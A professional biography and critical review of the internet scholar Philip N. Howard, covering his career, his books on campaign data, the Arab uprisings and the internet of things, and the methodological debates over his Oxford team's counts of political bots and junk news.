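# Philip N. Howard: A Professional Biography

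## Education and academic posts before Oxford

Philip N. Howard is a Canadian social scientist who studies how governments, parties, campaign consultants and protest movements use the internet. He is Professor of Internet Studies at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), which the University of Oxford founded in 2001 to study the social, economic and political effects of digital technology. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Philip Howard*, he also directs the university's Programme on Democracy and Technology. He co-founded the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a Zurich-registered scientific body that assesses research on threats to the media, platforms and institutions through which people get and share information, and, according to IPIE's *Philip Howard*, is now its President. Around the US presidential election of 2000, Howard observed and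 interviewed political technology consultants. He described practices, such as the trade in data about voters, that have since become a concern of legislatures. He has testified on misinformation before the US Senate, the UK Parliament and the European Commission.

### Degrees and dissertation

Howard earned a BA in political science at Innis College, University of Toronto, in 1993, an MSc in economics at the London School of Economics in 1994 and a PhD in sociology at Northwestern University in 2002. Howard's *Professional Biography* shows that only his doctorate is in sociology, though writers often call him a sociologist.

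Northwestern University's *NU Sociology Dissertations* (2018), a departmental list that goes back to 1927, has only one Howard for 2002, "Phillip Edward Norfolk", with the dissertation *Privatizing the Citizen*. The list does not give supervisors and Howard does not name them in the biography, so it is unclear who advised the thesis. The title fits what he was writing at the time. That year, in *Network Ethnography and the Hypermedia Organization*, Howard (2002) proposed using social network analysis to choose which people or organisations to study by close observation. A little later, according to an author note on the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln's site, he was preparing a book manuscript called *Politics In Code: Franchise and Representation in the Age of New Media*.

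A sociologist of the internet had few institutional homes in those years. The OII was brand new, and *New Media & Society*, the journal that published the 2002 article, was only on its fourth volume. The best guide to what such a person worked on is a review of the field by Howard (2017), in *Digitizing the Social Contract*. (The date belongs to the archived copy. Howard wrote the article early in his time at the University of Washington, and the newest works in its bibliography are from 2002.)

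Most researchers were looking for "media effects", meaning changes in what voters knew or did once they went online. Optimists expected the internet to bring citizens closer to government and to let people talk to one another instead of receiving messages from a television. Pessimists pointed to anonymous attack sites, and to evidence that campaigns already left less educated voters behind and that heavy internet use made people more withdrawn. A third group had found almost no effects and liked to compare the internet to C-SPAN, the American channel that broadcasts the proceedings of Congress. Few people watched C-SPAN, and measures of political sophistication had not improved since it went on air.

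Howard largely sided with this last group. Internet technologies, he wrote, "are not agents, but structures": they pattern social outcomes but do not cause them. On this view, researchers had been studying the wrong people. Voters had changed little, but professionals had greatly changed how they produced political messages, and surveys of voters could not detect this. Howard therefore based the article on fieldwork with the people building the tools, at a data-mining company and at a political action committee that helped lobbyists find sympathetic members of the public. Following the sociologist Paul DiMaggio and colleagues, he also argued that the work was urgent, because designers were making choices that would shape use of the internet for decades, and researchers could still watch them do it.

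From fieldwork in two organisations, Howard could learn how consultants think and what they build, but he could not rule out effects on voters' behaviour, which he allowed might take longer to appear. He needed survey data to study ordinary users, which made his first fellowship important. He was the first politics research fellow at the Pew Internet & American Life Project, a research group in Washington, D.C., that surveyed Americans about their use of the internet. With Lee Rainie of Pew and the communication scholar Steve Jones, he published a 2001 article on how Americans were taking up the technology, and he later cited it for the finding that a third of the electorate had used the internet to research candidates in 2000. In *Routledge Handbook of Internet Politics*, Chadwick and Howard (2009) thanked Rainie for sharing data with several of their contributors.

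### The University of Washington

Howard's main employer before Oxford was the University of Washington in Seattle, where he joined the Department of Communication as an assistant professor. The dates of his promotions are less clear than their order, but he was still an assistant professor in August 2007, an associate professor by the time the handbook came out, and a full professor by about 2013. The Tow Center's *Philip Howard* gives the broader title he used from then on, professor of communication, information and international studies.

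The study of internet politics matured over the same years. The handbook, which Howard edited with the British political scientist Andrew Chadwick, ran to 31 chapters, and its introduction opens with the claim that internet politics "has entered the social science mainstream". Howard contributed to the field's growth partly by organising research. According to CircleID's *Philip N. Howard*, he directed three research projects at Washington, on digital activism, on information technology and political Islam, and on access to information worldwide, with money from the National Science Foundation and a research group at the chip maker Intel.

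For the last of these, the World Information Access Project, Howard and a team of students gathered figures on equipment, prices and websites country by country, and published them in short briefing booklets. For the 2006 report, they compared the distribution of technology in 1995 and 2005. According to the University of Washington's *Report finds growing inequality across global information society* (2006), mobile phones and internet access had spread more evenly around the world over the decade, while computers, secure servers and internet hosts (machines with their own address on the network) had become more concentrated in a few rich countries. From this, Howard predicted, a year before the first iPhone, that the five billion people still offline would probably come online through mobile phones, and for much of the world he was right.

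The team also studied what people found online and in which language. Of 165 national libraries, two-thirds had websites in English or offered an English translation, although at most a fifth of the world's people spoke English. So people in Cairo or Jakarta, who spent a larger share of a day's income on an hour in a cybercafé than people in London, also found less local material. The findings on civic life were more encouraging, with nearly 10,000 civic groups online in 152 countries.

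The 2007 report returned to prices. Between 2000 and 2005, the cost of an hour online fell from 26 to 7 percent of an average day's income in the wealthiest cities, and from 40 to 14 percent in developing cities. The gap halved in percentage points, but the relative gap grew. People in developing cities paid about one and a half times as large a share of their income as those in the wealthiest cities in 2000, and twice as large a share in 2005. The researchers stressed the relative gap.

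For the rest of the 2007 work, the team searched for the official websites of political parties in 212 countries, covering 3,217 parties in 2007 alone, and compared the results with data from 2000 and 2005. According to the University of Washington's *Muslim political parties grow online but digital divide continues to widen* (2007), fewer than 50 parties in Muslim countries had a website in 2000 and more than 200 had one in 2007, most of them secular. The share of parties in those countries with a website rose from 16 to 38 percent, reaching the same level as in the rest of the developing world.

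The percentages are a safer guide than the counts. If fewer than 50 parties made up 16 percent of the list, it had around 300 parties at most, and if more than 200 made up 38 percent, it had over 500. The list must therefore have grown a good deal between the two counts, which accounts for some of the fourfold increase. The finding on Africa calls for similar caution. The university announced that the number of internet hosts there had declined, but the figures it gave were shares of the world total, 1.6 percent in 1990 and 0.7 percent in 2005. Because the world total was growing fast, the number of hosts in Africa could have risen even as its share fell.

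A count of websites also doesn't show whether anybody read them. Howard went beyond the data here, and thought the figures probably reflected a wider growth of political talk on blogs and mailing lists. In 2007, more than three years before the Arab uprisings, he told the university's press office that the internet had toppled no dictator, but that "no democratic movement can topple a dictator without the Internet". This is close to the thesis of his later books about the uprisings.

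### Stanford, Princeton and Columbia

Two later fellowships took Howard away from Seattle, one at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences and one at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The Stanford center frees scholars from teaching for a period of residence so that they can write. Howard lists this fellowship in his biography without a date or project, so tying it to a particular book would be a guess. At the Princeton center, computer scientists and engineers work alongside people from public policy. According to Slate's *Philip N. Howard*, he was there after becoming a full professor at Washington. His evidence had so far come from interviews, surveys and counts of websites, and the obvious benefit of Princeton was daily contact with people who understood how the systems worked.

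He also taught at Columbia University and was a researcher at its Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The project there was called "Who RTs Whom?", using the Twitter abbreviation for "retweet".

### Budapest

In 2013 Howard joined Central European University (CEU), a private English-language university in Budapest founded by the financier George Soros, while keeping his Washington chair. As first Founding Professor, he helped design and launch a new School of Public Policy at CEU, and he became director of its Center for Media, Data and Society. When he took on the centre, he said in *Interview About the Center for Data, Media and Society* that he hoped to make it a "key node" for academics, journalists and public intellectuals working on the social effects of digital media.

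The job put him in Hungary, where the government was tightening its hold on the press. In September 2014 he wrote about this in a *New York Times* essay, "Hungary's Crackdown on the Press". In the opening, which the Oxford Internet Institute reprinted in its *New York Times* (2014), Howard raised the problem with the European Union. He wrote that Hungary had "embarked on building Europe's most controlled media system", and that in August the European Commission had agreed to give the country nearly 22 billion euros in economic assistance. He described Prime Minister Viktor Orbán as a politician with real electoral support whose policy was an autocratic crackdown on the press, and cited the "partly free" rating from Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights.

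That rating is milder than the essay's language. In the Freedom House report, available as Refworld's *Freedom of the Press 2014* (2014), Hungary scored 35 on a scale where 0 is best and 100 worst. The European countries Belarus and Russia were in the lowest category, "not free". Howard's phrase makes better sense as a claim about where Hungary was heading, and Freedom House largely agreed with him about that. Its analysts wrote that many observers thought the 2010 media laws had weakened constitutional guarantees, and that a 2011 Constitutional Court ruling and later amendments had done little to limit a new media regulator controlled by the governing coalition.

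The Committee to Protect Journalists (2014) was also alarmed. That October it sent a delegation to Hungary, its first full advocacy mission to a member state of the European Union, and made much the same complaint, that the EU paid Hungary billions of euros a year but was reluctant to use this leverage.

The reaction in Hungary was less friendly. The day after the essay went online, Howard (2014) asked fellow sociologists for comments in a mailing list post, *nyt op ed on nasty internet media politics in Hungary*. He added that he was getting "plenty of derision from anti-Soros community", a reference to the founder of the university that employed him.

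Accounts differ on when the Budapest post ended. Some extend it into 2016, but Howard gives the dates as 2013 to 2015. In March 2016, the press release for the Oxford chair he took up that July, *Philip Howard Appointed as Professor of Internet Studies* (Howard, 2016), said he was moving from Washington's Department of Communication and did not mention CEU. This omission is only weak evidence that he had left CEU, because he had held both professorships at once, so 2015 is likelier but not certain. He kept a courtesy appointment as a professor in the Seattle department after moving to England, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Professor Philip Howard*.

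## Early books on digital politics, 2002 to 2015

Before he left Budapest, Howard had studied a few Washington consulting firms, then compared the politics of whole regions, and then made a forecast about the world's connected devices. He focused throughout on the people who build and control the equipment, but his methods and the strength of his evidence varied considerably from book to book.

### The managed citizen

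Howard (2005), in *New Media Campaigns and the Managed Citizen*, asked what information technology had done to the American political campaign as an organisation between 1996 and 2004. (Cambridge University Press brought the book out in October 2005, but Howard and most others cite it as 2006.)

Howard designed network ethnography, the method of his 2002 article, to overcome two problems in studying online campaign consultants. They worked in many small firms and did much of their business at a distance, so an ethnographer in one office would miss most of it. Charting who worked with whom would cover the whole trade but show little about how its members thought.

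The researcher first spends time in the field to learn who belongs to it and where its boundaries are. The researcher then carries out a social network analysis, a mathematical description of the ties among those people or organisations, which can identify central figures, tight clusters and the few people who connect one cluster to another. The researcher uses this analysis to choose sites or subgroups for long observation and interviews.

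The method's advantage is in choosing cases. Ethnographers often find people by asking each interviewee to suggest the next, which can keep them inside one circle of acquaintances. *Network Ethnographies in Journalism Studies* (2020) credits Howard's method with a way to avoid this bias. Anderson, one of its authors, had used the method in Philadelphia, where he mapped the links among local news sites and blogs before deciding which newsrooms to observe and which bloggers to interview. But a map also has blind spots, since a consultant who leaves few traces will hardly appear on it, however influential he is.

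Few researchers took up the method at first, and some who did changed it. As of 2016 the two journalism scholars had found only a handful of uses, and at least one researcher had cited Howard but left out the network analysis. Berthod, Grothe-Hammer and Sydow (2016), in *Network Ethnography*, gave the same name to a different design, in which researchers collect network data and field notes in parallel and use each to correct the other. They mention Howard only in passing, as one of several researchers who had already combined the two techniques. Howard has a better claim to the name, and to a clear procedure for choosing cases, than to the general idea of mixing the methods.

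For his own fieldwork, Howard followed the 2000 election cycle from autumn 1999 to January 2001. He attended dozens of specialist conferences and the national party conventions, observed some projects from the inside and interviewed 35 leading consultants. His most vivid material concerns a data-mining company and a political action committee that he called DataBank.com and Astroturf-Lobby.org. Howard explains in a footnote that both are composites, based on 18 consultancies he studied between 1999 and 2003. The book has four such organisations, according to its appendix, *Method Notes on Studying Information Technology and Political Communication* (Howard, 2009). The disguise protected his sources, but nobody can check the scenes against a real firm, so they are best read as Howard's picture of how the trade worked.

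DataBank.com began in the early 1980s as an address service for direct mail. Then a political scientist asked to survey the people on its lists, and the owners agreed on condition that they see the results. The owners matched the answers to the respondents, turning a mailing list into a database of political opinion. Staff looked for more data in newspapers, think-tank reports and marketing research. Where they had only an average for a block or postcode, they attached it to each person who lived there.

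The richest source was credit card records. The firm had earlier helped an alliance of card companies defeat a privacy bill in Congress, and it later gave a subsidiary of one of those companies a large stake in exchange for credit histories. By the time of Howard's visits, the firm held basic information on 150 million registered voters and detailed profiles of four in ten American adults. A customer could buy two facts about each of a thousand people for about 50 cents. Some of these people had consented to the first use of their data but not to its resale and merger with other records, and others had not consented at all.

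The firm also tested messages. It gave selected households a free WebTV box, which put the internet on a television set, and in return a household member might have to answer a weekly survey. Howard watched one lobby group use the system. The group decided on a Monday that it needed radio advertisements in Chicago, and recorded four versions on Tuesday. The firm played them to 200 Chicago households on Wednesday and had results by Thursday night. The winning version was due on air the next Monday.

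At Astroturf-Lobby.org, the work started with a lobbyist's cause. A consultant whom Howard calls Mark explained that the chlorine lobby needed to claim so many thousand "chlorine lovers". His job was to count them and find out which districts they lived in, and he did not always need to contact them. The staff used a program called VoteMover to estimate how many letters, calls and emails it would take to sway a particular member of Congress. They derived its formulas from past campaigns that the firm and its clients considered successes, so it is hard to tell whether the formulas were sound or just a sales pitch.

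The firm's clients included Amnesty International, which bought much the same service as the chlorine lobby. When news of a torture case came by fax from Turkey one afternoon, the staff sent sympathetic members an appeal within about an hour, and the Turkish government released the prisoner within 48 hours. Howard credited the members' letters with the release, though from Washington he could hardly tell why officials in Ankara acted. The case shows why he refused to treat the tools as simply sinister.

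In an astroturf campaign, named after a brand of artificial grass, professionals organise what looks like spontaneous support from ordinary citizens. Howard (2008), in *Astroturf Grows Best in Election Season*, a mock gardening guide for a political science newsletter, wrote that such a movement starts "around the board room table, not the kitchen table". Its members may sincerely share a grievance, but they have no contact with one another, since each deals only with the campaign's website, emails and volunteers. This lack of contact is a useful test for astroturf because it doesn't depend on who paid or whether the cause is good. Howard's forecast that colourful astroturf would dominate the 2008 election has held up less well, as that year is now better known for the volunteers who organised through Barack Obama's website.

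Howard developed two ideas about citizenship from the fieldwork. He took the term "thin citizenship" from office computing, where a "thin client" is a machine that has little software of its own and relies on a central store. The thin citizen has little political memory, responds quickly to a simplified question and then goes back to other things. In 2000, for example, the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, was pleased to be recruiting "light greens", people who wanted to save a local species but did not think of themselves as environmentalists.

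Campaigns guess what thin citizens want the rest of the time by consulting each person's data shadow, the profile formed by purchases, subscriptions, voter records and website visits. Howard thought the data shadow increasingly stood in for the citizen in politics. Lobbyists could claim to speak for people who had never heard of them, based on what those people had bought.

His third term, political redlining, adapts the American word for how banks and insurers marked off poor or minority neighbourhoods and offered residents worse terms or refused to serve them. In *Political Redlining and Issue Publics*, an extract from the book, Howard defined it as restricting people's future supply of political information based on assumptions about their demographics and opinions. This happens when a campaign designs its services for likely voters and ignores everyone else, or when someone filters the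 news that a website's subscribers receive. Howard also applied the term to people who narrow their own supply by choosing a few favoured sources.

The term "redlining" is a stretch for readers who ask for environmental news and skip the rest, because they made a choice they can reverse, while a family that a bank refused had no say. The core of the idea is stronger, because campaigns can exclude people without meaning any harm. One client told Howard that targeting nonvoters would be a "big waste of time", which is sensible for any single campaign. But if every campaign reasons this way, people who seldom vote hear from nobody and have even less reason to vote. Howard expected the elderly, the poor and racial minorities to suffer most, but he inferred this from other kinds of inequality and did not measure it.

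All of this supported Howard's claim that new media had changed the production of political culture more than its consumption. An opinion poll traditionally gives each respondent equal weight, as an election does. A consultant with a database can weight people by how much they care, where they live and which legislator they might sway, then present the result to that legislator as public opinion. The tools also became cheap enough for small groups to run their own campaigns. In the appendix, Howard described the process as an evolution in which technology and organisations changed together, and avoided calling it a revolution.

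Much of Howard's evidence on how well the tools worked came from people selling them. The political scientist Eitan Hersh (2015) later tested this in *Hacking the Electorate* and found that American campaigns depended mainly on public records, such as party registration and voting history, and that commercial data about shopping added little. His finding suggests that the data shadow was less accurate than DataBank.com's staff told their customers, and perhaps less accurate than Howard believed, though it does not affect the ethical complaint about consent.

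Academics received the book well. Howard's publisher quotes a notice in *Political Studies Review* that called it important and "excellent". The American Sociological Association's section on communication and information technologies (CITAMS) gave it the 2006 prize. *Book Award*, the section's own list, confirms this. The International Communication Association named it an outstanding book in 2008. Some biographical notes add a prize from the American Political Science Association (APSA). Neither the publisher nor the OII lists one, and APSA's *Information Technology and Politics Section Award Recipients* shows no book prizes before 2010, so that award remains unconfirmed.

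### Political Islam and the Arab Spring

Howard's next large study, *The Digital Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2010), again examined infrastructure, this time in countries where the government might own the network. He asked whether the spread of the internet and mobile phones had helped Muslim societies become more democratic. He compared 75 countries with sizeable Muslim communities from the mid-1990s to about 2010, looking at how the state, political parties, journalists and civic groups in each used the technology. He also considered older explanations for democratization, such as wealth, education, inequality and dependence on fuel exports.

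Howard studied 75 countries, which are too many to narrate one by one and rather few for a statistical model with many variables. He used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), the sociologist Charles Ragin's method for finding which combinations of conditions accompany an outcome. In the "fuzzy-set" version, the researcher scores each country from 0 to 1 on how fully it belongs to a set, such as "countries with an active civil society online". The score for a combination is the lowest of the individual scores, so a country that scores 0.9 for being connected and 0.3 for being wealthy scores 0.3 for being both.

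A condition counts as sufficient for an outcome if countries that have it also tend to have the outcome. In terms of scores, x (the condition) should be no higher than y (the outcome). Two measures summarise how nearly this holds:

consistency = Σmin(x,y) / Σx

coverage = Σmin(x,y) / Σy

Consistency measures how far the condition stays within the outcome, and coverage measures how much of the outcome the condition accounts for. Suppose three invented countries score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 for online civil society (the condition) and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 for democratic transition (the outcome). The lower scores in each pair are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 1.5. The condition scores add up to 1.6 and the outcome scores to 1.8, so consistency is 1.5/1.6, or 0.94, and coverage is 1.5/1.8, or 0.83. Consistency is below 1 because the second country's condition score (0.6) exceeds its outcome score (0.5).

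High figures like these do not prove that online civil society caused the transitions. A third factor, such as a growing middle class, could have produced both, or a political opening could have come first and let civic groups go online. The formulas include no dates and no information about conditions the researcher left out. They can also give a high score to an irrelevant condition. If every country in the sample scored 1 for the outcome, any condition would have a perfect consistency of 1.

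The scores also involve judgement, and small changes can matter. In *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground*, Krogslund, Choi and Poertner (2015) reran three published fuzzy-set studies and found that minor changes in the settings shifted the results. When they added randomly generated variables, the method often included them in the combinations it identified as sufficient. QCA is better at narrowing down the explanations worth investigating than at choosing between them.

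Howard concluded, as he had in 2007, that the internet was necessary for a democratic revolution but did not cause one. He found that some young democracies were growing more durable and some authoritarian states were becoming less restrictive, while elsewhere rulers used the same networks for control. Tunisia and Egypt did not fit his pattern of change at the time, but within months of the book's publication protesters had driven out both countries' presidents.

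He returned to the subject with Muzammil Hussain, a former student at Washington, in *Democracy's Fourth Wave?* (2013). The title refers to the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who had counted three historical waves in which groups of countries became democratic. Howard and Hussain compared the states of the Middle East and North Africa during the uprisings of 2011 and asked why some regimes proved fragile and some movements succeeded. The factors they considered included income, inequality, unemployment, the number of young people, fuel exports, censorship, and internet and mobile phone use. No single factor was enough to explain the outcomes, but digital media, especially mobile phones, appeared repeatedly in the simplest combinations of factors that fitted the results.

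Howard and Hussain also described a sequence that began with activists spending years building ties online. Then an incident that the state media ignored, such as the self-immolation of the Tunisian street seller Mohamed Bouazizi, set off anger that spread by phone and Facebook. Street protests followed, then foreign attention, and then a climax in which the regime gave way, made concessions or cracked down. The Egyptian government cut off the internet and mobile phones on 28 January 2011. They argued that this backfired because people went into the streets to find out what was happening.

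Navid Hassanpour (2014) supported them on this in *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest*, which traces how the Egyptian protests spread to more places once the networks were down. But the finding is awkward for the larger thesis. If the revolt grew fastest on the day nobody could get online, the internet can't have been essential at that point, and its contribution must have come earlier. Zeynep Tufekci and Christopher Wilson (2012) found evidence of this in *Social Media and the Decision to Participate in Political Protest*. In their survey of about 1,000 Tahrir Square protesters, social media users were more likely to have come on the first day, when turning out was most dangerous and numbers mattered most.

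Other researchers thought that Howard and Hussain had the order of events wrong. *Social Media and the Arab Spring* (Wolfsfeld, Segev and Sheafer, 2013) compared countries across the region and found that a surge in social media use was much more likely to follow a surge in protest than to precede it. *Blogs and Bullets II* (Aday and colleagues, 2012) examined clicks on links shared on Twitter during the uprisings. Most came from outside the countries concerned, so Twitter seems to have done more to inform people abroad than to organise protesters. The study is weaker evidence about text messages and Facebook, which mattered more locally. *The Arab Spring* (Brownlee, Masoud and Reynolds, 2015) explained the survival of regimes with hardly any reference to media. It argued that rulers with oil money or an inherited throne could count on the loyalty of their security forces, and that other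 rulers were vulnerable.

Later events weakened the hopeful reading more than any of these critics did. Egyptians elected Mohamed Morsi president in 2012, and the army removed him in July 2013, the year the book came out. His successor, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, built a harsher police state than Hosni Mubarak's. Under a 2018 law, regulators can treat a personal account with more than 5,000 followers as a media outlet. Tunisia looked like the success for much longer. It adopted a democratic constitution in 2014 and held free elections, but in July 2021 President Kais Saied suspended parliament. He then ruled by decree, replaced the constitution and made spreading "false news" online punishable by prison.

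The fourth wave did not arrive. A narrower claim still holds, that digital media helped people who distrusted their government find one another and turn out before it could react. That kind of help does not enable a movement to write a constitution or keep the army out of politics. Howard and Hussain had put a question mark in their title, and in the same year they edited *State Power 2.0*, a collection on how authoritarian governments were learning to use these tools. Howard's argument that states adapt describes Egypt and Tunisia since 2013 much better than his more optimistic argument does.

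### Pax Technica

In *Pax Technica* (Yale University Press, 2015), Howard turned from phones and websites to the "internet of things", the network of cars, thermostats, cameras and other everyday objects with sensors that send data automatically. He forecast that it would become the most powerful tool of political communication ever built. Phone records show whom a person calls, but data from a house full of connected devices also show when that person sleeps, travels and has visitors. Whoever controlled such data would hardly need to ask people for their opinions. The book thus extends the idea of the data shadow from a person's purchases to most of daily life.

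The title of *Pax Technica* is modelled on Pax Romana, the long peace under Roman rule. Howard expected the large technology firms and the governments that relied on them to form a pact that would bring some stability. States that depended on the same networks would hesitate to attack them, and citizens could use their devices to expose abuses and organise services where government was weak. He also expected rivalry between networks of devices, with China's as the main challenger to the Western one.

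Unlike the earlier books, this one had no data set that could settle its main claim, because most of the devices did not yet exist, so Howard argued from examples and trends. He was right about the rivalry, as the American campaign against the Chinese equipment maker Huawei soon showed, and he was right to worry about security. In October 2016 attackers used the Mirai software to take over large numbers of poorly protected cameras and routers and knock major American websites offline. But the devices spread more slowly than the industry had promised. Cisco had predicted 50 billion connected devices by 2020, and the research firm IoT Analytics counted about 12 billion that year.

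*Pax Technica* is least convincing in its argument for the peace its title describes. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite extensive digital connections between the two countries and the West, and both armies made cheap networked drones a main weapon. Howard's reasoning about deterrence applied at most to attacks on the networks themselves, and governments have steadily continued sabotage and spying there too.

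Howard's practical proposals do not depend on the peace. He wanted the public to have a say in the design of the internet of things while engineers were still settling its standards, a point about timing he had also made about the web more than a decade earlier. He argued that owners should be able to find out who ultimately benefits from the data their devices collect, and to send some of it to civic groups, scientists or charities of their choosing. A critic could fairly reply that this accepts too much surveillance from the start, since companies would still collect the data. Howard thought the collection was coming anyway and that the open question was who else would get to use the data. The book also warned about political bots, which are automated social media accounts and became the centre of his work at Oxford.

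## Oxford, computational propaganda and public recognition

Howard moved to Oxford with a grant to study political bots. He was a senior research fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute from January to June 2016, and in July he became Professor of Internet Studies and a fellow of Balliol College. He was the institute's director of research from September 2016 to March 2018, then its director until March 2021.

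### Directing the institute

The Oxford Internet Institute (OII) picks its director from its own faculty, for three years at a time. According to its *Announcing the OII's next Director* (2021), a steering board chooses the director, who also chairs the board, and the university's Social Sciences Division approves the choice. In early 2021 the board had 15 seats, including some for senior managers, established professors and representatives of the research staff. One member was Helen Margetts, the political scientist who had directed the institute from 2011 until Howard took over.

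There is little public information about what Howard changed. The OII credits him with "new revenue generating initiatives" but does not name them. The clearest change is in teaching. A Medley of Potpourri's *Oxford Internet Institute* (2020), a blog's copy of an encyclopedia entry, lists new degrees in social data science from 2018 and 2020. Howard can take only part of the credit for the first, since planning for a 2018 opening had to begin while Margetts was in charge. In his *Director's statement on anti-racism* (June 2020), Howard described understanding and ending technology's part in racial and gender inequality as core to the institute's mission.

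In January 2021 the OII announced that Victoria Nash, Howard's deputy, would succeed him as director when his term ended on 23 September. In March it brought the handover forward to the 26th because Howard wanted more time to help governments and civil society tackle Covid disinformation. Nash stayed until 2025, when Scott Hale replaced her.

### The propaganda project

In 2014 Howard predicted that politicians in democracies would soon use algorithms to manipulate public opinion over social media, as some authoritarian governments already did. He called this computational propaganda, a term that covers algorithms, automated accounts and the use of personal data. The bots in this research include partly automated accounts, and many are harmless. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023) cites bots that collect news for people who choose to follow them.

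The project began at the University of Washington, where Howard worked with Samuel Woolley. The US National Science Foundation funded the first stage, from 2014 to 2016, which studied how people make bots and how to detect them. The European Research Council funded a larger study of bots and political debate in Europe from 2015 to 2020, and the Ford and Hewlett foundations later supported the American work. The research continues as Oxford's Programme on Democracy and Technology.

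Howard's team published much of its work as "data memos", short papers released within days or weeks of an election without peer review. Journalists could use them while the story was still news, but other researchers could find the mistakes only after publication. The team also wrote studies that took longer, including a 2018 book of country cases that Woolley and Howard edited. From 2017 Howard and Samantha Bradshaw compiled an inventory of governments and parties that organised manipulation on social media, which grew from 28 countries in the first edition to 70 in 2019. The first edition said that the campaign of President Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines had paid people to post in his support. When a reporter asked Duterte about it in July 2017, he called Oxford "a school for stupid people".

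### Counting bots in the 2016 election

The best-known memo, *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election* (Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley, 2016), appeared nine days after the 2016 US presidential election. It examined how much of the Twitter conversation about the vote came from automated accounts.

They chose 47 hashtags and sorted them into pro-Trump, pro-Clinton and neutral groups. From 1 to 9 November they collected tweets with those hashtags through Twitter's free public feed, which supplied at most one percent of all tweets at any moment. They collected 19.4 million tweets from 3.7 million users and analysed 18.9 million of the tweets, sorting each by its combination of hashtags. They labelled an account "highly automated" if it posted at least 50 times a day with one of the hashtags, or 450 times over the nine days.

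About one in 900 accounts met this test, 4,160 in all, but they produced 17.9 percent of the traffic. The 20 busiest averaged more than 1,300 tweets a day, a rate few people could keep up by hand.

The memo's most quoted result was that highly automated accounts posted about five pro-Trump tweets for every pro-Clinton one. That ratio partly reflected the lead of pro-Trump hashtags among all users, which was almost three to one. Highly automated accounts produced 22.9 percent of pro-Trump tweets and 13.6 percent of pro-Clinton tweets, so the automated share was less than twice as high for Trump. Hashtags are also a rough guide to opinion, because the team counted "#Trump" as support for Trump even though his opponents could use it too.

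Kollanyi and his co-authors went further and described the automation as "deliberate and strategic", partly because programmers seemed to switch their bots off after the election. But the data ended on 9 November, the day after the vote, and a human volunteer who took that day off would have produced the same pattern.

They admitted that some very active people might reach 50 tweets a day, and that the accounts were probably not all bots. But a day later the project published a public question-and-answer page, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Resource for Understanding Political Bots* (2016), which referred to "around 19 million bot accounts". The team had collected about 19 million tweets and had labelled only thousands of accounts.

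### The objection from busy humans

The German data journalist Michael Kreil made the most direct attack on the 50-tweet rule. Kreil (2019) called it an untested assertion and named people who tweeted more than that, such as the novelist Cory Doctorow, at 142 a day. He then counted the tweets from 306,954 verified Twitter accounts over nine days. He found that 1.46 percent posted at least 450 times, compared with 0.11 percent in the Oxford sample. Those accounts produced 30.7 percent of the verified group's tweets. He argued that verified users would include more bots than the Oxford election sample if the rule were applied to them.

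The comparison is not quite fair. Kreil counted every tweet an account sent, while the Oxford team counted only tweets with its election hashtags, so its threshold was much harder to reach. His verified accounts also included companies and media outlets, which often use software to post. He showed that a high posting rate does not prove an account is a fake person, but he did not measure how often the Oxford rule was wrong.

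*Effects of Social Bots in the Iran-Debate on Twitter* (2018) described fixed limits like Howard's 50 tweets a day as arbitrary and suggested deriving one from the data. In its sample, a standard test for outliers gave a limit of 54, close to Howard's, but taking the busiest five percent of users gave 165.

In *Sourcing and Automation of Political News and Information over Social Media*, Bradshaw, Howard and colleagues (2019) renamed the busy accounts "amplifiers", a category that explicitly includes very active people. They kept the threshold, and replied that they had found very few humans who posted that often on the chosen hashtags. They also argued that more complex machine-learning methods flagged similar numbers of accounts.

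The first part of the reply is plausible, though they did not say how many "very few" was. The second part is weaker. Alessandro Bessi and Emilio Ferrara had used machine learning on tweets from earlier in the same campaign and also attributed about a fifth of them to bots, but they counted some 400,000 bots, roughly a hundred times as many as the Oxford team, so the two methods were hardly identifying the same accounts. The machine learning tools also have serious problems. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) inspected hundreds of accounts that researchers had counted as bots using Botometer, the most popular tool, and found no social bots among them.

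It remains true that about 4,000 accounts produced nearly a fifth of the sampled conversation, but how many of them were bots is still unknown. When Bradshaw and colleagues applied the rule to President Trump's State of the Union address in January 2018, only 15 accounts qualified, and most of those advertised goods and services. They thought Twitter's action against fake accounts might explain the drop, but they also followed only four hashtags this time, and a speech gives people less to tweet about than an election does.

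### Junk news and the charge of bias

The team also studied what kind of news people were sharing. It used the term "junk news" rather than "fake news", which politicians had begun to use against any report they disliked. It tested its news categories on tweets by users in Michigan in *Junk News and Bots during the U.S. Election* (2017), and refined them over almost two years.

In the final version, coders classified a source as junk if it failed at least three of five tests. They asked whether it hid its authors and owners or left errors uncorrected (professionalism), used emotive language and misleading headlines (style), relied on false claims or conspiracy theories (credibility), presented slanted opinion as news (bias), or imitated the look of an established outlet (counterfeit). For style, they read at least five front-page stories and failed the source if three of them used propaganda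 techniques. They judged whole websites, so an accurate story on a junk site still counted as junk.

Bradshaw and colleagues classified 710 sources this way and reported that Twitter users shared one link to junk news for every link to professional news during the 2016 election. That ratio holds only if links to WikiLeaks and Russian outlets are counted with junk news. Without those links, junk news sites accounted for 17.4 percent of the links and professional outlets for 22.1 percent, a ratio of about four to five.

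Twitter objected to the work on other grounds. In September 2017 the team reported that polarising and false content had been especially common in swing states. Twitter replied that outside research using its public data was "almost always inaccurate and methodologically flawed", partly because researchers could not see which posts its filters had hidden. Ferrara told BuzzFeed News, in *Researchers Are Upset That Twitter Is Dismissing Their Work*, that studies which count retweets already account for the filters, since people rarely retweet what they cannot see. Twitter's point about the lack of peer review was fair, but the company did not publish the data it held that could have settled the matter.

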